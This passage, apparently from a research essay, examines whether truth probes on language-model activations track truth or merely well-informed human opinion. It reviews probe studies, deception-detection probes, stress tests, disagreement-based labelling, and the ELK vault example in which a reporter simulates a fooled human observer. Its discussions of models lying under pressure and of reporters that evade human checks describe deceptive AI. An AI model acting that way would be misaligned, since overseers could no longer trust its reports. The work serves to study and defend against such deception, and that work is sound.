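Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both g and h from the training activations. A probe trained on what was left failed on other topics. A probe can therefore fit the labels on cities by using features that have little to do with truth on other topics. Testing it against labels on other checkable topics can reveal these features, but not B.

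### Correct answers and answers the model thinks are correct

A probe trained to detect correct answers might instead detect whether the model judges them correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on cases where an answer's correctness and the model's judgment differ. Lu sampled eight answers per question from each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. From each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer. Lu counted only judgments where the model gave either yes or no a probability of at least 0.7.

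In Lu's example, a model multiplies 14 by 14, gets 197 instead of 196, and assigns a probability of 0.86 to that answer being correct. A probe for correctness should score this answer lower than a correct answer that the model rejects, and a probe for the model's judgment should score it higher. Lu read the activations at the end of the answer, before asking for the judgment, so the probe could not just detect the model's "yes".

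The questions came from two domains, mathematics and the names of people in films. Lu trained a simple probe on correct and incorrect answers in one domain, without using the model's judgments, and tested it on the conflicting cases in the other. In all eight tests (four models, two directions of transfer), the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that the model had rejected. The probability of this ranking ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

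Lu next estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's judgment, using all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected. The judgment direction still predicted judgments in the other domain, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction did worse than chance at predicting correctness, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. In tests on two multiple-choice collections, the judgment direction was again above chance in all 16 comparisons and the correctness direction below chance in all 16, although not all of these differences were statistically clear.

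These cases were deliberately unusual, drawn only from the model's confident judgments on questions where it could produce both right and wrong answers. Correctness and the model's judgment agree for most answers, so the results don't show how often a correctness probe would be wrong in ordinary use. The model's "yes" might also reflect an answer's fluency or a tendency to endorse its own answers.

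The findings do not count against T, which by definition is wrong wherever the model is wrong. If a model calculates that 14 × 14 is 197, its truth feature should accept 197. But the model would probably also predict that a well-informed person would accept 197, so B would accept it too. Lu's experiment casts doubt on the idea that correct labels produce a probe that follows the facts even when the model gets them wrong. It leaves open whether the probe follows the model's view of the facts or the model's view of what informed people think.

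### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result by separating a model's output from what it can work out. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, for a total of 96. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 46 as the sum of 15 and 21.

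Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the one the model has learned to give, so the training could find a feature for either, which they describe as underspecification. Where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that reads the correct answer should give Alice's answer even when the prompt names Bob.

The probes usually tracked the correct answers rather than Bob's. The researchers placed each probe's AUROC on a scale where 0% matched a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 100% matched one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on activations from both possible answers, reached 89%. In a harder test, they trained it on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, about three quarters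 of the way from the bottom of the scale (0.53) to the top (0.87).

The choice of layer also mattered here. Probes on middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training context. The difference between layers resembles what Jayabahu found in the ally and rival game, where probes reversed only in later layers. It is also compatible with Lu's result, if the fine-tuning changed the models' outputs without changing the answers they would otherwise have reached.

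The hard questions involved such things as larger numbers and smaller cities, which people can still add or look up, so moving from easy questions to hard ones is only a little like moving from C to U. Well-informed people would give the correct answers whether the prompt named Alice or Bob, so a probe that read B would have succeeded just as a probe that read T would. The experiment does count against a third candidate, a feature for whatever answer the model is about to give.

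Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without any examples of his mistakes. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced an unusual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This method could help catch a model that switches from honest answers to false ones. It might not catch a separating statement, because a model that always represents both truth and informed belief need not produce an unusual pattern when the two differ.

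### Changing the instructions used to train a probe

Some probes learn to detect deception from instructions instead of true and false statements. The model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came before. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the last five tokens of the sentence, so the probe's input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false.

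They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the collection of facts, the layer, and the tokens from which they read activations. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROCs, the layer for 2.7%, and the facts for 2.5%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

The effect was largest on a test of whether models lie under pressure about facts they know. A probe trained with the usual instructions, which ask the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised this to 0.697. The researchers chose that pair of instructions for its results on the same test, which could exaggerate the gain. But when they chose using a random half of the examples, they picked the same pair in nine of ten attempts.

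Across ten tests of deception, probes trained with the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each test raised it to 0.797. Probes trained directly on examples from each test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contained enough information to do much better, but training with the usual instructions did not produce probes that used it.

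In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the usual probe marked the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may mark truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would be close to detecting the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game. Jayabahu mentions the score of 0.374 as an example of the kind of result that perfect aliasing can produce, but did not test whether aliasing caused it.

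These results suggest that changing the comparison the probe learns from may matter more for choosing between T and B than using more varied facts. But all the deceptive instructions asked for some form of dishonesty, such as a bluff, a hoax or a partial truth. Even a well-informed person can honestly say something false, so comparing honesty with dishonesty doesn't show whether a probe would detect honest mistakes.

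### Whether truth has one direction

If T were a single direction used for every subject, truth probes trained on different tasks should resemble one another. Two papers that Lu discusses seem to differ on whether they do. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the directions were nearly perpendicular across tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that truth directions were more consistent in more capable models, and that some probes carried over from simple statements to logical combinations of statements and to question answering.

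The findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the probes for two tasks share a component of length 1, and each also has a component of length 3 that helps only on its own task. If all these components are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two probes is 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, so they look almost unrelated even though both use the shared feature. Whether a probe works on the other task depends on how much its extra component disturbs the scores there. Bürger and colleagues' leftover directions for cities are an example of such components.

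Capable models might also have a stronger shared feature than weaker ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which Lu cites, proposes that truth directions lie on a continuum from broadly shared to domain-specific. But even a direction that worked on every checkable task could be the direction of B. In Lu's experiment, the direction for the model's own judgment transferred best.

The role-playing study by Sturgeon and colleagues comes closest to finding separate directions for truth and for a community's beliefs. Their probe for what a historical era accepted was nearly perpendicular to their truth probe. The era probe's training data may partly explain this. All the claims were false and only the era's attitude to them varied, so information about truth could not have helped the probe predict the labels. Like mixed-context fitting, this design keeps one label from predicting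 the other, but it does so by holding truth constant.

It shows that a probe may detect past opinion without relying on truth. A similar test for present informed opinion would require labels for mistakes that experts still make.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found that training can change how a truth probe scores statements. Open Character Training teaches a model a character's outlook using examples of how the character would respond and describe itself. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B defended falsehoods that people believed in its character's era 62% of the time when challenged. A model given only ordinary fine-tuning on the character's answers did so 14% of the time. The truth probe's scores for these falsehoods also rose by 0.124 on the scale from the average false statement to the average true one.

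Two truth probes gave different results on a model trained to speak as Darwin. A probe retrained on the altered model gave modern truths that Darwin would have rejected lower scores relative to truths he would have accepted. The original probe did not show this change. Sturgeon and colleagues note that the altered model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, which agrees with the retrained probe. But a model trained to speak as Darwin might deny modern truths whatever it represents internally. The retrained probe could be detecting a real change in what the model represents as true, or it could have begun to track what Darwin would have believed.

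## Stress tests for choosing between probes

The two probes that gave different results for the Darwin model were both trained on correct labels, so we can't tell from their training which to trust. Engineers often compare ordinary predictors with a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a check on a contract, an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave. The test uses inputs on which a predictor that breaks the contract would behave visibly differently from one that meets it.

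Held-out testing also checks a contract, but this contract only requires average error to stay low on more data from the training distribution, and both T and B satisfy it. A truth probe must meet a broader contract, which requires its verdicts to follow the truth even where well-informed people are wrong. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers check things it implies, for instance that the probe works on every topic and that rewording a statement doesn't change the verdict. Failing such a check counts against a probe, but passing it helps choose between T and B only if B would have failed.

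### Stratified tests

A stratified test splits a labelled test set into groups and compares performance across them. Fairness studies, for example, group photographs of people by skin type. The test needs correct labels in every group and a record of which group each example belongs to.

With truth probes, the groups could be topics, or affirmative and negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports results for probes trained on affirmative statements about the locations of cities. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. If 5% of a test set were negated, such a probe could still be about 95% accurate overall.

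The most useful grouping for choosing between T and B would combine truth with informed opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for past opinion. For each historical character they wrote 120 statements of each of these kinds:

- true today and accepted in the character's era
- true today but rejected in that era
- false today but accepted in that era
- false today and rejected in that era

A probe that tracks truth should give higher scores to the true statements, regardless of what people at the time believed. Researchers cannot build the same test for present informed opinion unless they know which mistakes experts still make. They can sort statements in U by topic or wording, but they cannot calculate a probe's accuracy in any group.

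### Shifted tests

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. For example, engineers may add noise to photographs or take new ones with a different camera. The old labels still apply after adding noise, because noise does not change what a photograph shows, but new photographs must be labeled.

Researchers often run shifted tests on truth probes by training them on one task and testing them on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes across tasks including biology questions, simple arithmetic and longer word problems, and found that they often failed to generalize. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes generalized on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama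 3.1 8B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, as success.

Passing a test under one shift is also weak evidence that a probe will pass under another. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple neural network mathematically and showed that, for any trained predictor, they could find a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled its error but had little effect on other predictors that were equally accurate on ordinary data. The shift that matters for a truth probe is the one from C to U, and researchers have no labels in U to score the probe against.

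### Contrastive tests

A contrastive test compares a predictor's outputs on matched inputs, such as two versions of a sentence. If the difference between the inputs should not affect the answer, a predictor that gives different answers must be wrong about one of them. The test needs no labels, so it works on U. For example, nobody knows whether dark matter consists of axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, but a truth probe should give the same answer for "Dark matter consists of axions" and "Axions make up dark matter", and the opposite answer for their negations.

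Changes unrelated to truth can affect existing probes a good deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on statements presented alone with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two kinds of probe pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. When a probe was trained in one condition and tested in the other, its performance fell sharply at some layers.

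Canavan and colleagues made irrelevant changes to solutions to math problems. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement was the most prominent of these features in the model's activations.

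Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, separated truth from what a user expects. They preceded each statement with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect falsehoods. They counted true statements as lies because those went against the user's expectation. With these labels, a probe that follows truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that follows the expectation should have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they followed neither reliably.

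Training on all the datasets together, which resembles mixed-context fitting, produced a probe that did well on each but was not a truth probe. The labels for the dishonest-person statements reversed truth, so a probe that fitted both these and the ordinary statements must have used something other than truth alone.

B would pass most contrastive tests, because neither rewording a statement nor having one character agree with it changes what well-informed people think of it. A matched pair can separate T from B only if truth changes while informed opinion stays the same, or the reverse. Changing opinion alone is difficult because the view of specialists is evidence about the truth. If a prompt reports that most specialists now reject a claim, both B and T should change.

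### Detecting a disagreement and deciding who is right

Researchers can compare two probes' classifications of U without labels, and the number of disagreements gives a minimum for the probes' combined errors. If the probes disagree on 30 of 100 statements, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one probe is wrong on 15 or more. If they never disagree, choosing between them does not change the results on those statements, although both may be wrong.

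This gives some protection against what Canavan and colleagues call silent failures, where a method stops working and nobody notices because there are no labels to check it against. The protection is limited because several probes that all read B would agree with one another. To choose between two probes that disagree, we need labels for some of the statements on which they differ, or a requirement that T meets and B does not.

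One such requirement is that a probe that reads B should match the opinions of well-informed people on almost every statement in U. Researchers cannot label U for truth, but they can survey these people for their best judgment of each statement. In the collection of 1,000 statements, T and B disagree on 30 of the 100 uncheckable ones, so a probe that reads T should match the survey on about 70. If researchers have both probes, one should match the survey on nearly all of those 30 statements and the other on almost none. The survey goes beyond the trusted labels, so premise P3 no longer holds.

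The Alignment Research Center considers a similar test for recognizing a human simulator, which checks whether it helps predict human answers outside the training data. It objects that a complex reporter could disguise the simulation, though a linear probe has much less room to do so. But the survey can show only that a probe does not read B. A probe that reads B but makes errors on 30 of the 100 statements would also match about 70 answers, and so might one that reads some third feature. The survey also depends on how well the model estimates informed opinion, and it reveals little if T and B differ on only a few statements.

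### Facts hidden from the observer

Another possible requirement comes from the Alignment Research Center's example of two vaults that look the same on camera. An honest reporter should answer differently for the two vaults, but a human simulator should not. One proposal was therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state.

The Center replies that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers. It could randomly pick one of the worlds that fit the picture and describe it, so its answers would vary but not with the facts. Researchers therefore have to check that the answers change in the right direction. A reporter that varies at random has an even chance of giving the safe vault the higher score in any pair, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so in ten pairs in a row. But researchers can only run this check if they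 know which vault is safe.

To test probes, the two texts in a pair must differ in a way that people can see but not interpret, because a language model given the same text twice produces the same activations. (In the vault, the sequence of actions provides this difference.) For example, researchers could recruit pairs of writers, only one of whom grew up in Scotland, to describe the same event. Suppose readers cannot tell which writer is Scottish, but the model can from small habits of wording. On the statement "The writer of this passage grew up in Scotland", T would differ between the two passages, while a feature for what informed readers think would not.

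The researchers know the answer because they chose the writers. People can often set up a fact that others could not work out afterwards, such as a subtle flaw planted in a computer program, so no one has to solve a question that is beyond human ability. But if the model's category of well-informed people includes the researchers, B will change along with T. As with the Bob models of Mallen and colleagues, someone knows the answers, so such pairs do not show directly how a probe will behave on mistakes that all experts share.

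One of the prize-winning proposals suggests a way to extend a known fact beyond what people can observe. A robber steals the diamond while raising in front of the camera a screen that shows a film of the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. A person watching the video can see the screen go up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then changes from "gone" to "still there", while the direct translator's answer hardly changes because what happened in the room hardly changed.

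The proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. The Center objects that nobody knows how to measure a small change in the world from the predictor's activations. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. Even in the world, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

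For a linear probe, a general penalty on jumps would also add very little. Between two statements x and x′, the score before the logistic function changes by

θ · (φ(x′) − φ(x)),

which is at most the length of θ times the distance between the activations. Every probe with weights of the same length obeys this limit, whether it reads T or B. Penalizing jumps therefore amounts to penalizing large weights, which ordinary training often does already.

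A series that people build themselves is more promising. Someone could hide the same error in calculations of ten, a hundred and ten thousand lines, and ask whether each result is correct. The result is always wrong, but beyond some length well-informed readers would miss the error and accept the result. The output of a probe that reads B should change at around that length.

The model may also fail to carry out the calculation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes became less accurate once a statement required counting over a list of just three cities. If a probe's output changes once the calculation reaches some length, researchers would need to determine whether the probe tracks human opinion or the model no longer computes the answer.

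### Confidence where people have no opinion

Burns's suggestion for the last bit assumes that a very capable model can answer some questions that no person can. On these questions, a feature for human opinion should score near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should score near 0 or 1. This would distinguish the two candidates without anyone needing to know the right answers.

One reply is that people can be confidently wrong. A guard who watches the altered video and thinks it shows everything relevant will be sure that the diamond is safe, so B will be as confident as T. Burns answered that the researchers choose the questions and can pick ones on which people have no real opinion. Suppose no trial has compared two drugs, and informed doctors would give each even odds of being better, but the model has pieced together an answer from scattered reports.

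Burns's answer works if a single direction carries B for all statements. Researchers could then identify the direction using toss-ups and reject it everywhere, including where people are confidently wrong. The answer is less convincing if a probe relies on different features for different kinds of statement, as some probes in earlier experiments seem to.

A probe's score may not measure confidence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that some kinds of probe only learn where to put the boundary between true and false. To correct for the effect of larger weights, researchers can divide a probe's average distance from the boundary on toss-ups by its average distance on checkable statements. Rescaling the whole probe changes both distances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

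Unrelated features, such as topic and wording, still affect this comparison. Suppose that on toss-ups T typically moves the score 2 units from the boundary and B only 0.2, a tenfold difference. If unrelated features independently contribute about 2 units to either probe's score, the typical distances become √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 and √(0.2² + 2²) ≈ 2.0. The score of the probe that reads T is then typically only 1.4 times as far from the boundary as the score of the probe that reads B.

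Canavan and colleagues found that existing methods often gave confident scores when they should not have. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, and wanted the political claims to score near the middle. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share would be 100% if every political claim scored exactly in the middle, and about 50% if the political scores were as spread out as the mathematical ones. It was below 60% for every unsupervised method and every method trained on easier labelled examples, even though some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

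Political claims are not ideal for testing Burns's idea because many people have firm opinions about them, and Canavan and colleagues call the mixture of topics unrealistic. But the result makes it risky to take a confident score as evidence that a probe has found the model's own answer. If the model does not know which drug is better, T and B should both be uncertain, so a confident score would not be evidence of either.

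### Training on what novices can check

Researchers can also put less-informed people in the position that experts are in now. They train a probe on statements that novices can check, then test it on statements that only experts can check. In this surrogate test, novice opinion stands in for B and the experts' verdicts for the truth. The researchers can use those verdicts to choose between a probe that follows novice opinion and one that does not.

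Sturgeon and colleagues' statements could provide a historical version, although they wrote them for another purpose. A probe would be trained on truths that an era accepted and falsehoods that it rejected, then tested on truths that the era rejected and falsehoods that it accepted. Truth and the era's opinion would always agree in training and always be opposites in testing, like the secret bit and the prescribed answer in the ally and rival game.

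Recent studies come close to this by moving from easy tasks to hard ones without changing who supplies the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on similar statements about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, whereas a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations contained much of the needed information, but the probe trained on the easy statements did not capture it. The paper suggests this may be because the model can handle two cities by comparing two facts and only has to count when the list is longer.

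In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. This is weaker evidence about the choice of training data, because even a probe trained on equations with three operations reached only 0.59 with one prompt. The model may not have worked out the answers, leaving little for any probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop. The study used only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

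Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple comparisons of two numbers and used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B. An unsupervised probe reached 0.75 with the smaller model when trained on equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. Mallen and colleagues' score of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions is in the same range.

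Studies that train whole language models on easy examples have also had conflicting results, according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). Some found that this worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard examples, while others found that hard examples helped much more. So a good result for one model and task is not strong evidence about another.

Even after a perfect result with novices and experts, we would still have to infer that the gap between novices and experts resembles the gap between experts and the truth. This inference has some support. In both cases the labels are correct but cover only what the labelers can check, so a probe could fit them by tracking either the truth or the labelers' opinion, which may differ on everything else. If one training method produced probes that tracked the truth beyond what schoolchildren could check, then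 beyond what students could, and then beyond what general practitioners could, it would be reasonable to expect the same method to work a little beyond what experts can check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) relies on a similar extrapolation to get better answers from language models. It trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling the model how good each one is, and then, when the model is in use, asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

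The main objection is that a probe that reads B would also pass the surrogate test, because well-informed people correctly answer every question that experts can check. Passing therefore rules out novice opinion but not B. The two gaps also differ in the model's training data, which includes textbooks that correct novices' mistakes but no text that reliably corrects the mistakes experts still make. T may therefore be accurate up to the limit of expert knowledge and much less developed beyond it.

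Passing the surrogate test is weaker evidence for T when we are unsure whether the two gaps are alike. Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce a probe that reads T or one that reads B, and there is a 50% chance that the gaps are alike. If they are, a method that produces T passes the test 90% of the time, and one that produces B passes 10% of the time. If they are not, both pass 90% of the time. The overall chance of passing is then 0.9 for T and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 for B, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of T by only 1.8. If the gaps were certainly alike, it would multiply them by 9.

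On the same assumptions, the chance of failing the surrogate test is 0.1 for T and 0.5 for B, so a failure multiplies the odds in favour of B by 5. The test therefore gives stronger grounds for rejecting a training method than for approving one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same inference for AI agents that learn from research tasks people can supervise and then work on tasks people cannot. People would not need to evaluate the harder work if they could predict how skills carry over to it, but confirming that they can predict this requires getting better at evaluating that work. For probes, that means getting trustworthy verdicts on at least some statements where T and B disagree.

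## Finding labels that separate the candidates, or keeping them all

Premise P2 restricts the labels to C, where T and B never disagree. If researchers could get correct labels for even a few statements on which T and B disagree, the odds between the two would change quickly. How many labels they would need depends on how they choose the statements and who supplies the labels.

### How many labels it would take

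Suppose that a share q of the statements people can label are separating statements. The probability that n randomly chosen labels include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In C, q is 0, so this probability is also 0. In the earlier collection of 1,000 statements, q is 3%, so the chance rises from about 70% with 40 labels to 95% with 100. Choosing only from the 100 uncheckable statements would raise q to 30%, and ten labels would then give a 97% chance. If researchers labeled only the 30 statements on which the two probes differ, a single correct label would separate them.

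Real labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose that labels on separating statements are right 90% of the time and that T is right about all of these statements. Each label that agrees with T then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each label that agrees with B divides them by 9, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With even starting odds, a lead of two labels gives 81 to 1 and a lead of three gives 729 to 1. If T is right about only 80% of the separating statements, a label agrees with it 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Each label then changes the odds by a factor of only 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. The odds pass 99 to 1 at a lead of five, which would typically require about ten labels.

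These labels have to be accurate on the separating statements. A panel of well-informed people would get all 30 wrong, so their labels would always favour B. Asking only about statements on which the probes differ would make this worse, because the panel would then get every question wrong. The labels need to come from a source that does not share the panel's mistakes, such as an experiment or a newly discovered record.

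### Training classifiers to disagree

Asking only about disagreements is an established technique called disagreement-based active learning. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a 1994 algorithm of this kind and a quantity, the disagreement coefficient, that governs how many labels it needs. The calculation starts with all the candidates that differ from the right one on at most a share r of inputs. It then divides the share of inputs on which at least two of them differ by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for r above a chosen minimum. With only T and B, both shares are 3% and the ratio is 1. If T had ten rivals, each differing from it on a separate 3% of statements, the ratio would be 10, and each correct label on a separating statement would rule out only one rival.

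This technique requires several candidates to start with, but ordinary training returns only one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed a way to obtain several. In its example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can fit the labels by recognizing either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which of two such classifiers is right.

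Their method trains a network with several heads, which are small classifiers that share the network's features. Every head learns to fit the labelled photographs. The heads also process unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier, some of which might show cows on sand. On these, training reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

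where a and b are the two heads' answers, p(a, b) is how often that combination occurs, and the sum runs over all combinations. I is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. An optional further term discourages a head from giving the same answer for every unlabelled photograph.

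The researchers then label the photographs on which the heads' outputs differ most and keep the head that gets the most right. In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only against water and landbirds only against land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, ordinary training reached 7.0% accuracy, and the new method, with two heads and 16 labels, reached 82.4%. Even with four labels, it did better than two other methods with 128. The improvement was much smaller on chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. For patients without a drain, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

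The labels helped with the birds only because the heads differed in the right way. When the researchers trained two networks independently and used labels to choose between them, accuracy on the hardest combination was 36.0%.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For T and B over the whole collection, Δ is 0.03, and 95% confidence would take about 9,700 labels. On the separating statements alone Δ is 1, and nine labels would be enough. The formula is more cautious than the earlier calculation because it doesn't assume that the two heads agree everywhere else, but it also shows how much there is to gain from asking about the right statements.

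A later paper, *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), uses the labels to weight the heads instead of choosing one. A head that gets L labelled examples wrong receives a weight proportional to e^(−L). If five labels on separating statements all agreed with T, a head that read T would have e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one that read B. The researchers applied the method to reward models, using up to five comparisons from each user or task, and improved accuracy by 20% across 32 tasks. But reweighting can only use what the heads have learned. On judgments of harmlessness, it raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 73.3%.

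Minimizing mutual information would also be a poor way to find T and B. Suppose that each classifies half of the 100 statements in U as true and that they differ on 30. Then I = 0.7 ln(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.08. Two probes that differed on 50 statements could have I = 0, so training would favor them over T and B.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that needs only a minimum for how often the candidates differ on the unlabelled data. The method trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the examples where they already disagree most. With the minimum set to 10%, it did better than earlier methods across six datasets when the candidates actually differed on 10% of examples. With the minimum set to 50%, it did best when they differed on half or more, but poorly when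 they differed less. The researchers used the right answers to match heads to features, so their results show how well the heads captured the candidate features, but not whether anyone could identify the right head without those answers.

In all these experiments, people could label the separating examples. A landbird over water, for instance, is about as easy to recognize as one over land. With T and B, though, nobody could label the 30 statements the procedure would pick out. Research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, has the same limitation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents in situations where the two goals conflict, which requires access to such situations and a reliable reward in them. The paper acknowledges that researchers may need other assumptions if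 they cannot access any such situations before deployment.

Lee, Yao and Finn also describe how to choose between heads without labelling new examples, by highlighting the part of a photograph that each head relies on. If one head uses a vehicle in the picture and the other uses a handwritten digit beside it, a person can see which is relevant to recognizing vehicles. Highlighting words in a statement would not distinguish T from B, because both depend on what the whole statement means.

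### When uncheckable statements become checkable

Laudan and Leplin pointed out that what people can observe changes over time, and so does what they can check. C grows as forecasts come due, researchers publish drug trial results and archives open. If new evidence settled half of the 100 uncheckable statements, and was equally likely to settle any of them, it would settle about 15 of the 30 that separate the candidates.

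To use this evidence, researchers would have to record the probes' outputs before the question is settled or keep a copy of the model from that time. A newly settled question helps mainly with models whose training data end before the answer appeared. A model trained after a drug trial may have the result in its training data and can infer that well-informed people know it too. T and B then agree on the statement, as they do on ordinary checkable statements.

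Forecasts often resolve quickly, but they provide noisy evidence, because even a good estimate will often be wrong about a chance event. Suppose that when T and B disagree about a forecast, T is right 60% of the time. Each resolved disagreement then changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so T must be right 12 more times than B for the odds in its favor to pass 99 to 1. That would typically take about 60 resolved disagreements, or 200 forecasts if the probes disagree on 30% of them. Researchers could collect that many forecasts about elections or company earnings within a year or so.

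The remaining difficulty is that statements that resolve soon may differ from the rest. A probe that read T on company earnings might still read B on the causes of a disease. But this evidence has an advantage over the surrogate test with novices and experts, because it includes cases where the best-informed people of the time were wrong.

### Better-informed rivals

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways for people to label more difficult cases, and found that each rules out the existing human simulator but allows a better-informed one. In their first proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks for three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong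 answer, but one that simulates someone who checks for all 100 can match the operator's labels. This second reporter fails only when the tampering depends on something people don't understand at all, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors.

People could then use AI assistants to learn about such effects. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and effective. Even so, some knowledge may take fewer resources to acquire by training a network to make predictions than by any research that people can follow. For instance, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. A reporter could therefore simulate people who know everything the assistants can teach them with a given amount of resources, and still miss something the predictor has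 learned.

Their most speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions. The search might produce a model that predicts the video very well but contains nothing corresponding to a diamond or a robber. People would then have no obvious way to use it to label whether the diamond was still there.

The same thing can happen with probes. Suppose new evidence settles 20 of the 30 separating statements in T's favour. B disagrees with all 20 labels, so it is no longer a candidate. But B′, a feature for what people who knew the new evidence would think, fits every old and new label and differs from T only on the other ten statements. The share of statements in the enlarged C that separate T from B′ is again 0.

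The new labels still help, since a probe that reads B′ is wrong about 10 statements instead of 30. Fewer errors are less reassuring in the vault, where the AI system searches for plans that people will approve. Even if the reporter is wrong about only a few plans, the search may find one of them.

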